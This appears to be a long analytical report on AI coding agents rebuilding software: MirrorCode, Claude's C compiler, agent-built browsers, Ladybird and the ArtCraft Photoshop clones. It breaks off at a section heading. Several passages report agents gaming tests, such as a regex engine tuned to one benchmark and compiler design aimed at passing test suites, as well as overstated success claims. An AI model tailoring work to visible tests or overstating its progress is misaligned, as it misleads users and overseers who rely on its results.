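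Models released since then do better on similar tests. *ProgramBench* (2026) also requires agents to rebuild programs from their behaviour and documentation alone, and forbids fetching the source code or wrapping the original program. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 13, 2026* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had completely rebuilt nine of the benchmark's programs, more than four times the previous best. The nine included SQLite, a widely used database, and FFmpeg, which converts and edits video and sound.

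FFmpeg is relevant because it does much of the work an image editor does behind its interface, such as decoding many file formats and applying filters to pixels. Programmers have worked on it since 2000. A perfect score covers only what the tests exercise, so the new version may well lack formats that no test used. Still, the result strongly suggests that such agents could write the code inside GIMP's filters.

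Rewriting is still not a solved problem. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) tests models on rewriting working programs in another language. At the end of October, Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked first with about 70%, and GPT-6 Astra scored about 68%. A run by Sonnet 5.5 took a little over three hours on average and cost $46.

GIMP's roughly $2 million would pay for more than 750 runs as expensive as the 19-day one. Newer models are not always cheaper. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1 on the same tasks, but GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5.

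### Did the models remember the code?

MirrorCode's targets are open-source programs, so the models have very likely trained on their code. A model that had memorized gotree well enough could reproduce it without working anything out from the program's behaviour, and its score would then be a poor guide to how it would do on programs it hadn't trained on.

Epoch AI screened the target programs for signs of memorisation and compared the findings with the agents' scores. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, the opposite of what one would expect if memorisation explained the scores. Epoch AI concluded that memorisation did not dominate the results, though it may have contributed to them.

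That conclusion seems right, but a handful of exceptions cannot show how much memory contributed. A model may fail to rewrite a hard program even when it remembers parts of it, and may succeed with an easy one without remembering any of it. It can also remember how a program is organised, or which cases gave its developers trouble, without being able to reproduce the code, which must be harder to screen for.

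On the benchmark's current leaderboard, agents write most programs once in Go, a mainstream language, and once in Ada, which has far less public code. This gives some protection against copying from memory, since an agent rebuilding gotree in Ada can't simply copy out the original Go, though remembering it would still help. Epoch AI also keeps three of the 25 targets private. The leaderboard leaves out the smallest programs and allows ten times as many tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) for all but the largest, so its scores are not comparable with the paper's.

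Some evidence also comes from outside the benchmark. In the April post from Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that agents had done well on several very large tasks, including some with no results online that they could have learned from.

For GIMP, memorisation is partly a help. An agent adding a filter can already read GIMP's code, and it can also draw on what it remembers of how Krita solved the same problem, if the licences allow it. But nobody outside Adobe can train a model on Photoshop's current code. If MirrorCode scores partly reflect memorisation, they overstate how well agents would reproduce the features that make up the gap, which only Photoshop has.

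### Why automatic checking helps so much

Greenblatt attributes the agents' success to a cycle of testing and fixing, which works unusually well in MirrorCode. To make a new test, the agent only has to run the original program on some input and save the output. It can then change its own program, run every test again and see at once whether the change helped.

A toy calculation shows how much tests can matter. Suppose that a project needs 1,000 decisions, that an agent gets each one wrong 1% of the time, and that a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. Without tests, the chance of success is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. If tests expose 90% of the mistakes and the agent fixes those, only one decision in 1,000 stays wrong, and the chance rises to 37%. If tests expose 99.9%, it is about 99%. Real mistakes are neither independent nor equally serious, but better tests should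 still raise the chance of success, even if the agent itself doesn't improve.

The same calculation explains why Greenblatt expects progress on these tasks to speed up. Halving the share of mistakes that an agent leaves uncorrected doubles the length of the project it can finish with a given chance of success. An agent that corrected all its mistakes could go on indefinitely. Redwood Research put the 50% time horizon on easily checked tasks at around 20 times the horizon on METR's mixed suite, and thought more than 100 times was plausible. Greenblatt had expected a factor of about four.

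Checking also helps in training, because an AI company can have a model attempt millions of tasks and reward it whenever the tests pass. This is much harder for tasks that need a person's verdict. For some tasks, the company can check the answer during training but the agent can't check it while working. Greenblatt suspects that these are much closer to the hard-to-check tasks than to the easy-to-check ones. If so, most of the benefit comes from the agent's ability to test its own work as it goes.

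The agents left Greenblatt's own two large software projects incomplete, and more time would not obviously have fixed their faults. They prioritized badly and tended to stop before trying the harder improvements. The code was poor, although Greenblatt has since found ways to make it mostly acceptable. *ProgramBench* likewise found that models prefer to write a program as a single file, which human programmers rarely do with anything large. MirrorCode's scoring ignores all this because it counts only the output, but somebody would have to maintain the code in GIMP.

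An agent can build software that does well on the tests it is given but badly on others. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu describes leaving an agent alone for a month to build a fast regular-expression engine, a program that searches text for patterns. After about two weeks, the engine roughly matched what is probably the fastest general-purpose engine in the world, and after two more weeks it was 1.4 times as fast on a large, respected set of speed tests. On a different set, it was ten times slower, and some searches took so long that Luu gave up waiting. Luu had told the agent not to tailor its work to the tests. Telling it that its score depended on a hidden set worked somewhat better.

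MirrorCode's hidden tests are very important, and an agent working on GIMP would need hidden tests too. An agent told to make GIMP paint faster on twenty sample images could well succeed on those and make everything else slower.

#### The change of forecast

These results also led Greenblatt to raise the estimated chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. This was partly because agents could do things Greenblatt had not expected yet, and partly because AI companies have some easily checked work of their own, such as building internal tools or writing a faster version of an experiment that someone has already specified exactly.

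Most AI research is not like that, which is why the forecast stayed well below 50%. Experiments are often expensive, and choosing or interpreting them takes judgement. When Greenblatt had agents try to improve something that people had already optimised heavily, the agents made only as much progress as an expert would make in a few days to a bit over a week. They mostly adjusted small details and seldom found a good new idea.

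Epoch AI found a similar contrast in its own work. In November 2026, Hong tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). On the research tasks, the models tended to stay with their first attempt, which is nearly the opposite of how agents behave in MirrorCode, where a failing test gives them a reason to try again.

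### Which parts of GIMP have a right answer

GIMP has a graphical interface, but it can also run from scripts without one, so an agent can test a large part of it much as it would test gotree. Photoshop accepts scripts too. On a computer with a paid copy, an agent could give it images and save the results without seeing its code.

For some functions this would work very well. A *blend mode* is a rule for combining two layers. In "Multiply", the program multiplies the two brightness values and divides by 255, so 128 over 128 gives 64. With 256 possible values in each layer, there are 65,536 pairs, which fit in one picture of 256 by 256 pixels. Running that picture through Photoshop once would give the agent the complete rule for such a mode. A blur depends on neighbouring pixels, so no single picture can cover every case. But blurring one white dot on a black background shows how far the program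 spreads each pixel and in what proportions, which fully defines a simple blur.

GIMP has had the common blend modes and blurs for years, so this would do little to close the gap. PSD import is more promising. Photoshop normally stores a flattened copy of the finished picture in the same file as the layers, for programs that cannot read them. An agent could open the layers in GIMP, combine them and compare the result with the flattened copy. It could repeat this for thousands of files that other people have made, without needing a copy of Photoshop. Where Adobe's newer features aren't fully documented, the agent could guess what a value means and check whether GIMP's result gets closer to the flattened copy.

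The comparison would have to allow for rounding. MirrorCode can require identical text, but two correct image programs may differ by one brightness level in a few pixels. Somebody has to decide how much difference is acceptable, and a retoucher would accept less than a casual user. The flattened copy also can't show whether text is still editable. An importer could turn every layer into plain pixels and get a perfect score, so separate tests would have to check that the designer can still edit the text and layers.

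| Part of GIMP | What a program can check | What still takes a person |
|---|---|---|
| Blend modes, simple filters | Pixels against Photoshop's or an older GIMP's | How much rounding to allow |
| PSD import | Combined layers against the file's flattened copy | Which features must stay editable |
| Conversion to CMYK | Ink amounts against Photoshop's, with the same settings | Whether the print looks right |
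| Saving | Time taken, and whether the file reopens unchanged | Little |
| Responsiveness | Delay between a pen movement and the screen | Which delays users notice, and on what hardware |
| Brushes | Whether a recorded stroke still gives the same pixels | Whether the brush feels right |
| Menus and panels | Whether each control works | Whether people can find it |

Further down the table, more of the checks only detect damage and don't give the agent a target. A test with a recorded pen stroke can show that a change has altered a brush, but not whether artists would prefer the new version. Copying Photoshop's brush exactly would supply a target, if the agent could feed the same stroke to both programs with the same pressure and timing. Even that comparison would miss the lag between hand and screen, which is a large part of how a brush feels. The brush engines in the AI-built Photoshop clones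 of October 2026 are a better guide to brush quality than anything in MirrorCode.

Responsiveness is less hopeless than layout, because an agent can measure a delay in milliseconds and reduce it. But no single delay is the right one, and Luu's regular-expression engine shows how an agent may go wrong when it has a number to improve. Hardly anything about layout can be measured without watching people use the program.

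Improving GIMP also differs from a MirrorCode task because the program already exists. A MirrorCode agent chooses its own structure, and nothing outside the tests depends on it. An agent improving PSD import would have to fit its code into GIMP's and keep old plug-ins and project files working. Those constraints make the job harder, but having most of the program already written makes it easier. Agents have also written a C compiler and web browsers, which are much larger than most of MirrorCode's targets, but those projects also started from scratch.

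PSD import would therefore be a much fairer test of agents than the whole gap between GIMP and Photoshop. Professionals care about it, and sample files are plentiful and contain most of the answers. If someone with a fork of GIMP gave the agents of late 2026 a month and a few thousand dollars to build an importer, and it still misplaced layers, that would be real evidence against the agents.

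## Compilers and web browsers built by agents

An agent rebuilding one of MirrorCode's programs can run the original whenever it is unsure how the new version should behave. An agent writing a new C compiler or web browser has no single original to copy, but it can use public standards, which describe correct behaviour, and public test suites, which contain many thousands of small cases with known right answers. It can run these tests without asking anyone what the program should do, so for much of the work they take the place of a specification.

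These programs are also closer in size to an image editor. Claude's C compiler has about 100,000 lines of code, somewhat fewer than Photoshop 1.0.1, and a browser that agents wrote for the company Cursor has more than a million.

### Claude's C compiler

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can carry out. In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write one for C, the main language of the Linux kernel. He reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that they worked for two weeks without internet access, wrote the compiler entirely in the language Rust, and cost just under $20,000.

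The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including the "torture" tests for GCC, a long-established free compiler. It could compile a version of Linux that boots on three processor families, as well as FFmpeg, several widely used databases and the game Doom.

Carlini let the agents choose their own tasks and spent most of the effort on the tests, because agents with a faulty test will work on the wrong problem. Each agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder, so that no other agent would take it. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. The Linux kernel was harder to divide up because it either works or doesn't. All the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

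Carlini got round this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the selected files were fine. If it failed, the agent gave some of them back to GCC and tried again to narrow down which file was responsible. Agents with different selections could then fix different bugs. The method depends on being able to combine files from both compilers in one kernel. Programmers porting GIMP's filters could similarly mix old and new code. But nobody outside Adobe can take the text engine out of Photoshop and run it inside GIMP. An agent comparing the two programs could see that a picture was wrong, but would have more trouble finding which part of GIMP caused the error.

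The compiler produced slower programs than GCC did, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. It relied on GCC for a small piece of code that starts Linux on x86 processors, because its own version was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. Its tools for the last steps of building a program were still buggy, and some projects did not compile. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but did not fully succeed, and he found that new features and repairs often broke things that already worked.

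Chris Lattner, who started the widely used LLVM compiler project, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). Lattner called it a milestone and compared it to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. But several design choices seemed aimed at passing the tests rather than solving the general problem, so Lattner expected the compiler to do badly on code outside its test suite. Its reported bugs seemed to confirm this. Lattner also thought Claude had in effect translated large parts of LLVM and GCC, which it had learned in training, into Rust. The work was therefore less independent of earlier compilers than the lack of internet access suggests.

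Carlini had given the same task to earlier Claude models. Opus 4.5 wrote a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. The compiler written by Opus 4.6, the next version, could compile many of them but still could not replace GCC. Much stronger models have come out since, so these faults are weak evidence about the agents of December 2026. But a program can evidently get very high test scores well before anyone would want to use it.

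### Cursor's browser and the one-agent browser

A web browser reads HTML, which holds a page's content, and CSS, which describes its appearance. It lays out the page, draws it, and runs any programs it contains, usually written in JavaScript. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, had agents build a browser from scratch. The agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Some only planned and assigned tasks, while others carried them out.

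Willison (2026) reports in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak. They had copies of the web standards to consult, and they compared screenshots of their pages with correct ones.

Two days after the announcement, a pseudonymous programmer published *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026). The programmer had tried to compile the browser, got 34 errors, and could not find a version among the last 100 that compiled cleanly. Cursor had shown a video and called the task extremely difficult, but had not explained how to run the program. The programmer thought a browser should at least compile and display a trivial page before a company implies that it works.

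Some of the errors were deliberate, because Cursor had chosen to accept a small, steady rate of them. Lin later explained in *Towards self-driving codebases* that when every change had to be perfect, a single typo had halted the whole system, because many agents tried to fix it and got in one another's way. Accepting some errors seems a sensible way to keep so many agents busy, but Lin adds that an agent then has to clean up a copy before release. Cursor had apparently announced its browser before anyone had done this.

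Within days Cursor added build instructions, and the browser then ran. Willison (2026), in *4 posts tagged “browser-challenge”*, opened Google's home page and found it mostly correct, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. Willison's own blog was legible, but a closing quotation mark was repeated in the wrong places. JavaScript did not work because the agents had disabled it while they were still writing that part. So embedding-shapes was right about what Cursor had originally published, but the agents had produced a rough browser for simple pages.

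Lin attributes several of the browser's faults to the instructions. Told to implement the web's standards, the agents went deep into obscure features that hardly any site uses. They paid too little attention to speed until Cursor set and enforced time limits. An early version without JavaScript had a structure that could not grow into a full browser. The standards defined correct behaviour, but somebody still had to decide which parts mattered most. A test suite that counts every test equally has the same weakness.

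embedding-shapes then tried a cheaper approach, with one agent and a person directing it. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that this took three days and about 20,000 lines of Rust. It used no outside Rust libraries, though it relied on the operating system to draw text and images. On Willison's blog it put everything in the right place and left out one picture. It was also limited to HTML and CSS, with no JavaScript, according to Feedbagel's *Building a Basic HTML/CSS Browser Using Human Intelligence and AI Assistance*.

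Cursor's browser had at least 50 times as much code but did not look proportionately better. The comparison is rough, since Willison tried only a few pages and Cursor's agents were also working on features that those pages don't use. Lin mainly wanted to learn how to coordinate agents and never meant the browser for real use. Still, an engineer who knew what to leave out seems to have been as useful as a great many extra agents. Even in Cursor's experiment, which produced only a prototype, judgement about what to build was probably scarcer than coding labour.

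The one-agent browser changed Willison's forecast. At the start of January, Willison had predicted that by 2029 somebody would have built a full browser mostly with AI assistance, with the existing test suites as the "cheat code". Willison was then surprised by the quality of Cursor's version, but did not expect such projects to compete with Chrome or Firefox any time soon. By the end of the month, Willison was predicting that a small team using AI would have built a production-grade browser, good enough for the public to rely on, by 2029.

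### Ladybird and the Web Platform Tests

The most likely candidate, Ladybird, already existed. It is an open-source browser with its own engine, the part that turns a page's code into what the user sees. Its founder, Andreas Kling, had worked on the engine behind Safari at Nokia and Apple. According to Kling (2024), in *Ladybird forks from SerenityOS*, Ladybird grew out of SerenityOS, an operating system that he began in 2018 and that had more than a thousand contributors by the time the two projects separated. When Kling announced Ladybird as a browser for other systems, Willison (2022), in *Ladybird*, noted the conventional view that a new engine would need a huge amount of money and many people working for years. Ladybird now has a small full-time team funded by donations and sponsorship.

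Ladybird's developers measure their progress with the *Web Platform Tests*, a suite that the makers of the main browsers share because websites have to work in all of them. Each test is a small web page. Some pages run a script that checks a result, such as the width of a box. Others check whether the browser draws them exactly like a simpler page that should look the same. One test can contain many subtests, and the published scores count these. A developer or an agent can check whether Ladybird handles some part of CSS correctly by running the relevant pages and seeing which ones fail.

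The team's first large use of agents relied on even stricter checking. Ladybird's JavaScript engine was written in C++, where small memory mistakes often become security holes. In February 2026 Kling used agents to translate part of the engine into Rust, which prevents many of those mistakes. The translated part reads JavaScript and prepares it to run. Kling (2026) reports in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* that the translation took two weeks and came to about 25,000 lines, and estimates that doing it by hand would have taken several months.

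Kling required the new code's output to match the old code's byte for byte. It did so on 52,898 tests from the JavaScript language's shared suite and 12,461 of Ladybird's own, with no new failures. Kling also browsed the web with both versions side by side to compare their output. He directed the agents with hundreds of short prompts, deciding what to translate, in what order and in what style, then had different models look for mistakes in the result. Ladybird (2026) made the Rust version the default that same month. The port saved months of labour, but it did not let users do anything new, so it hardly narrowed the gap with Chrome by itself.

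According to Ladybird (2026), the browser's developers gave agents the Web Platform Tests and asked them to fill in missing functions. The agents made many small fixes, and between 22 and 27 October the number of subtests that Ladybird passed rose from about 2.12 million to about 2.18 million. This closed roughly half the gap to Chrome's score. On 26 October Ladybird overtook Safari Technology Preview, which Apple uses to test upcoming features.

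| Browser | Subtests passed, end of October 2026 | As a share of Chrome's |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2,244,397 | 100% |
| Firefox | 2,189,315 | 97.5% |
| Ladybird | 2,184,722 | 97.3% |
| Safari Technology Preview | 2,172,990 | 96.8% |

Ladybird also became much faster that month. Its developers added a system that translates frequently used JavaScript into machine code while a page is running. To find bugs in the system, they had a program run the same JavaScript with and without it and compare the results, much as Carlini had used GCC. A web-based emulator of an old-style PC now starts Linux in 1.8 seconds in Ladybird, compared with 1.5 in Chrome. Ladybird also keeps many animations and the highlighting of links working while a page's script is busy. These freeze in other browsers, and as far as the developers know, only Ladybird can keep them running.

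### The alpha release, next to Chrome

The first version of Ladybird that people could install without compiling it themselves came out on 23 November. Sneddon (2026), in *Ladybird, the browser built from scratch, hits alpha*, counts four years of effort before that release. It was an alpha, an early version for people who don't mind faults, and it ran only on macOS and Linux. Kling (2026), in *Ladybird is now in alpha*, warned that some websites would not work, that the browser would sometimes crash and that the team made no promises about security. According to the Ladybird website, it isn't yet ready to replace an everyday browser.

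Willison (2026), in *Ladybird’s first alpha release*, was impressed by the browser. It felt fast, and most of the sites Willison opened worked. So did some demanding pages, including one that runs FFmpeg inside the browser to compress video. One page failed because it called a function that a note in Ladybird's source code already marked as missing.

Since most sites worked, the failing tests must be concentrated in features that few sites use. Ladybird fails at least 2.7% of the subtests that Chrome passes. If those failures were spread at random and a page needed 100 of the tested behaviours, only about 6% of such pages would work (0.973^100 ≈ 0.06). The suite's score could therefore rise by tens of thousands with little visible change for users if the new passes are all in rarely used features, or barely move when the browser gains the one function that a popular site needs.

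The suite can't detect some failures. A browser sends its name to every site it visits, and some servers send a different page to browsers they don't recognise. An engine that handles every standard perfectly can therefore still show a broken page. GeekRadar's *Ladybird’s browser is ready to try* (2026) reports that the home pages of CNN and *The New York Times* displayed properly only once Ladybird sent a different name. Sites will presumably stop doing this to Ladybird if enough people use it, but people are less likely to use it while sites look broken.

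Ordinary conveniences also arrived late. The browser gained a browsing history and proper download management in June 2026, and private browsing in July. In its August newsletter, Ladybird (2026) announced that the browser could play video on Twitch, pause and resume a download, and reopen the previous session's tabs. Chrome has had these functions for more than a decade. None is especially hard to program, and someone who uses a browser all day would miss most of them sooner than an obscure CSS rule. But the Web Platform Tests check how a browser handles web pages, so a browser with no browsing history could get a perfect score.

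Security is even harder to test. The tests mostly check that a browser handles a given page correctly, whereas an attacker looks for a page that nobody thought to test. Kling invited security researchers to break into Ladybird and expects new holes to keep turning up as part of the process. Willison plans to use the browser for anonymous reading but not to sign in to Gmail or GitHub. Safari's preview version passes slightly fewer subtests than Ladybird, yet a vast number of people rely on Safari every day, including for banking, which shows how much qualities other than test scores matter.

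### Is Ladybird a counterexample?

Ladybird disproves the strong version of the sceptic's claim, that coding agents do not narrow open-source gaps. A small team using agents brought the browser past Apple's preview browser and very close to Firefox on a public measure that rival browsers also use. But Ladybird has not closed the gap with Chrome, because most people who switched today would lose things they rely on.

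Most of Chrome's code is open source, under the name Chromium, as are the engines of Firefox and Safari. Ladybird's developers write their own engine instead of copying one, but the models they use have very likely trained on all three. Agents working on GIMP don't have this advantage, because Photoshop's code is closed.

AI's share of Ladybird's progress depends on the period. People built the foundations before agents were of much use, and Ladybird already passed Acid3, a well-known test of web standards, in 2022. At the beginning of October 2026 it passed about 94% as many subtests as Chrome did at the end of the month, and the five-day push added only about 3% to Ladybird's total. Agents had helped with some of the earlier work, since at least February, but nobody has published a breakdown.

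Agents deserve most of the credit for Ladybird's gains in late October. The browser gained about 12,000 subtests a day during those five days, compared with about 600 a day during the rest of the month. At the slower rate, the same gain would have taken more than three months. This comparison probably overstates how much the agents sped up the work, because the team spent much of October on speed and design rather than test scores, and because the agents may have collected many easy passes that nobody had tried to get before. Willison's chart also shows weekly code changes rising steeply from July to a peak in late October, and Willison attributes the project's recent pace largely to agents. But the developers chose when to use the agents and on what, and they had built an engine in which small fixes could add up.

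Ladybird also met nearly all the conditions that the GIMP argument assumes. Sponsors pay for the work, and the team uses AI every day. In June, Kling (2026) announced in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird* that only maintainers could change the code, and since then the people directing the agents have also decided which changes are accepted. Under these conditions, agents narrowed the measurable part of the gap within days. The remaining differences were mostly ones that the tests don't cover.

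GIMP could not repeat the October push even if its developers lifted their ban on AI code, because image editors have no equivalent of the Web Platform Tests. Browser makers share their tests because a site that works in only one browser causes problems for everyone. Adobe has no comparable reason to help GIMP match Photoshop, so someone else would first have to decide which of Photoshop's thousands of behaviours to test, then write the tests.

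## The AI-built Photoshop clones of October 2026

Programmers can open Photoshop, see what it does and copy it, even if image editors lack a shared test suite. On 3 October 2026 Brandon Thomas wrote on X: "I've vibe coded replacements to 7 of Adobe's apps in Rust." Thomas is the chief executive of ArtCraft, which also makes an AI image and video app. According to TechSpot's *Software is over*, his motive was frustration with Adobe's cancellation fees. PhotoCraft imitates Photoshop, and the other six imitate Lightroom, Illustrator, Premiere Pro, After Effects, InDesign and Acrobat. All seven are free and open source.

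This is the closest thing so far to a direct test of the GIMP argument. Somebody paid for agents to work on the gap, nobody at ArtCraft objected to AI-written code, and most questions about what to build could be settled by looking at Photoshop. The category that gizmo64k had called empty in May was no longer empty. But PhotoCraft had not reached parity by late November, and that is stronger evidence against the agents than GIMP's missing features are, although ArtCraft had been working on it publicly for only about two months.

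### What the agents produced

Thomas used Claude Opus 5.5, according to InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026). *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) examined the first 12 days of public development. By the end of that period, the suite had grown to 12 programs, with 2.6 million lines of Rust and nearly 31,000 automated tests. At least 61% of the commits credited an AI, most often Opus 5.5. The true share is probably higher, because an agent can commit code without a credit line.

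Dominik Sobania and Martin Briesch, researchers at German universities, followed 13 of the programs until 13 November. Rupture Brief Tech's *Coding Agents Wrote ArtCraft's First Code Before Outsiders Took Over* (2026) reports their results. Agents wrote almost all of the initial code, and then outside contributors, many of them also running agents, took over most of the work. PhotoCraft reached about 900,000 lines, roughly seven times as many as Photoshop 1.0.1. The first seven programs averaged about 300 code contributors each within six weeks. Popular open-source projects started before AI coding took about three years to reach that number, and GIMP had 91 contributors in all of 2021.

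PhotoCraft's developers also partly made up for the missing test suite by collecting hundreds of real Photoshop files and checking how PhotoCraft displayed each one. After about two weeks, it matched Photoshop on 146 of 170 test files, or 86%, according to Mandel, Choksi and colleagues (2026) in *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do*. If a designer's files resembled the test files, ten in a row would all look right about 22% of the time (0.86^10). A file that looks right may still have lost its editable text or layers.

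Programmers working by hand have taken far longer to do this kind of imitation. Wine, a free program that runs Windows software on other systems, began in 1993. Its developers learned what an undocumented Windows function did by writing small test programs and running them on Windows. Mandel and colleagues recount that Wine took 15 years to reach version 1.0. Wine was a different and probably larger project, and its developers released 1.0 only when they thought it was ready. Still, two weeks is a very short time to get most of a set of real Photoshop files to display correctly.

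### The forecast of parity within a month

At the launch, Thomas planned to reach 100% parity within a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Solo developer rebuilds Adobe Creative Suite in Rust using Claude*. Thomas later said on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, that the programs were "not anywhere close to ready". Both statements could be right, since the first was a forecast for November and the second described the programs in October. But a photographer who had read only the forecast would have expected a much better program.

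According to InfoQ, the project's roadmap listed it as 45% ready for real work, with another 2,300 to 4,100 agent-hours needed for full parity. An agent-hour is one agent working for one hour. *ArtCraft review* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the 45% as the developers' own rating of PhotoCraft alone. The agent-hours probably also cover only PhotoCraft, though InfoQ's wording could mean the whole suite.

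If the estimate of 2,300 to 4,100 agent-hours were right and the work could be split up, four to six agents running nonstop could finish PhotoCraft in a 30-day month (720 hours). If each of the other six programs needed as much work, the whole suite would take 23 to 40 agents. Cursor ran about 2,000 agents at once on its browser, so running either number was clearly feasible.

On the roadmap's figures, parity with Photoshop would also cost less than one programmer's salary for a year. Two of the MirrorCode runs cost about $6 and $18 per hour of running time. At those rates, 2,300 to 4,100 agent-hours would cost roughly $13,000 to $74,000.

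Seven weeks after the announcement, PhotoCraft had about 76% of Photoshop's breadth of features but was only 46% ready for professional use, according to the project's own figures, reported in *When rebuilding software gets cheap* (Neely, 2026). A week earlier, Thomas had told a conference that PhotoCraft had passed 60% feature parity.

| When | Figure for PhotoCraft | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
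| Early October | About 100% within a month | Thomas's forecast |
| About two weeks after release | 25–35% | Readiness for daily professional use |
| 13 October | About 45% | Professional readiness |
| Mid-November | Over 60% | "Feature parity", in Thomas's talk |
| 25 November | About 76% | Breadth of features |
| 25 November | 46% | Professional readiness |

On these figures, readiness rose by one point in six weeks. PhotoCraft almost certainly received a lot of agent time in that period. Sobania and Briesch found that outside activity on the suite rose from 500 to about 1,500 commits and pull requests a day in October, then slowly declined. As an illustration, if outsiders made 1,000 contributions a day, a fifth of them went to PhotoCraft, and each took an agent half an hour, PhotoCraft would have received 100 agent-hours a day. At that rate, it would have received all the hours in the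 roadmap's estimate in 23 to 41 days, and should have reached parity by about the time Neely wrote.

One explanation is that the score is too imprecise to show progress. The developers rated PhotoCraft at 25–35% and at 45% within days of each other. They had also changed their method once. At first they emphasised how many of Photoshop's features they had implemented. After users had tried the programs, they began to rate readiness separately, which gave a much lower number. Developers who become stricter as they learn what professionals need can improve a program a good deal without raising its score. ArtCraft's developers may also not have updated the figure. But the company still labelled PhotoCraft "Early alpha" on its website, *Capable open source tools*, in late November, so nobody there seems to have thought it was close to done.

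ArtCraft also spread its effort across many programs, with seven at launch, 12 within days and 17 by late November, including tools for spreadsheets and 3D textures. Thomas has described Photoshop as a proof of concept for rebuilding much other software, according to gen-ai.news' *AI Ambition* (2026). Parity with Photoshop was therefore probably not the team's top priority.

The main reason is probably that the estimate covered only the work people knew about. A roadmap lists known faults and missing features, but each new tester brings different files, fonts and habits and finds more. Between 30% and 40% of all commits and pull requests in the suite were bug fixes, up to twice the share that older projects had at the start. If every ten fixes reveal eight new faults, clearing a list of ten takes about fifty fixes, five times the estimate.

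So a lack of agent-hours was probably not what limited PhotoCraft by November. If it had been, the surge of outside help should have raised readiness by much more than a point. Either people did not know precisely enough what was wrong and had no test to show when it was fixed, or the agents could not do the remaining work however long they ran. Sobania and Briesch lean towards the second explanation and suggest that complex features and bug fixes still need people. But they did not separate people's bug fixes from agents', so their data can't show which explanation is right.

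### What people found when they tried the programs

Ernie Smith tried several of the programs on Linux in the first week, for Tedium's *What ArtCraft’s Vibe-Coded Apps Say About Adobe* (2026). They were fast and took up tens of megabytes, while Adobe's take up hundreds. PhotoCraft detected the graphics card at once, and Smith was editing a picture within a couple of minutes. Smaller details, such as colour pickers and secondary menus, were rougher, and DesignCraft, the InDesign counterpart, did not detect Smith's fonts until it was updated. Smith could still imagine making a small magazine with it.

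Downes (2026), in *Software is over*, had less success with LightCraft, the Lightroom counterpart. Photographers use Lightroom mainly to develop raw files, the unprocessed data from a camera's sensor. LightCraft could not import the raw files from Downes's camera and offered to edit the JPEG copies instead, which contain much less information. Downes thought closing the gap with Lightroom might take "more than a month. Maybe even a year."

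*Testing LightCraft* (Brennan, 2026) describes a much better experience by the end of November. Brennan, an experienced Lightroom user, found the editing controls very similar to Lightroom's, could copy settings from one photo to others, and exported pictures quickly. The only surprise was the folder they were saved in. The two accounts come from different people with different cameras, so they make a poor before-and-after comparison, but they are consistent with real improvement over those seven weeks.

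Popular AI tested the whole suite in mid-October. VectorCraft, the Illustrator counterpart, handled ordinary drawing jobs. PhotoCraft was useful for basic and moderate editing, but its biggest weakness was handling PSD files with complicated Adobe-specific contents. EffectCraft and DesignCraft had many familiar commands but failed at the core work of the professionals they were meant for. The reviewers concluded that the suite could not yet replace Adobe's for most professionals, and advised readers to test copies of their own projects before cancelling an Adobe subscription.

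Their explanation of the low readiness score is convincing. A command can exist but behave differently from Photoshop's, and an export can finish without an error but then fail in the next program. Counting menu entries reveals neither problem. An agent working down a list of missing features can miss them too, because it can tick off "smart objects" once the command works on a simple example.

AppleInsider's headline called the clones "pretty good", while Creative Bloq's, *I tried those free AI-coded Adobe Creative Cloud clones*, added that "they have some big problems". *AI software clones are coming for big-name companies like Adobe* (Dent, 2026), in Engadget, treated them as a threat to large software companies. Mandel and colleagues quote two other reviewers of PhotoCraft, one of whom found it "only just usable" and the other "glitchy, but real, Photoshop". These verdicts differ less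 than they seem to, because most people who opened a photograph and adjusted it were impressed, while people who brought a professional's files or habits ran into trouble.

### A dozen clones and their brushes

On 9 October a software developer who writes as Shokunin Studio published a survey of about a dozen AI-built attempts to clone Photoshop and other Adobe programs, plus dozens of forks. *A Dozen Vibe-Coded Photoshops, and Zero Decent Brushstrokes* (Hermes, 2026), a post on a blog written by an AI model, summarised the survey. The largest project had grown from 70 developers at one count to 165, who were submitting hundreds of pull requests a day through Claude. Shokunin Studio chose not to name this project, but it is probably ArtCraft.

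Shokunin Studio estimated that this project had spent more than $50,000 on tokens in two weeks. GIMP's roughly $2 million would last about a year and a half at that rate. The cheapest projects had cost about $2,000 each, the same figure Android Authority gave for Photon Studio, another AI-built Photoshop clone. If $2,000 is enough to build something that looks like Photoshop, the existence of another clone is weak evidence that it is good.

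The survey found that none of the dozen had a brush engine, the part of the program that turns pen or mouse movements into paint, as good as Photoshop's. The clones slowed severely on canvases larger than about 8,000 pixels on each side, while Photoshop ran smoothly on 100-megapixel photographs. The most popular clone froze briefly when users copied, pasted or undid changes on a billboard-sized canvas. Opening a file and saving it again sometimes damaged it. Colour management was unreliable, and common fonts were missing on some systems. Shokunin Studio concluded that using the clones was like going back to 1996.

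#### Why a large canvas is hard

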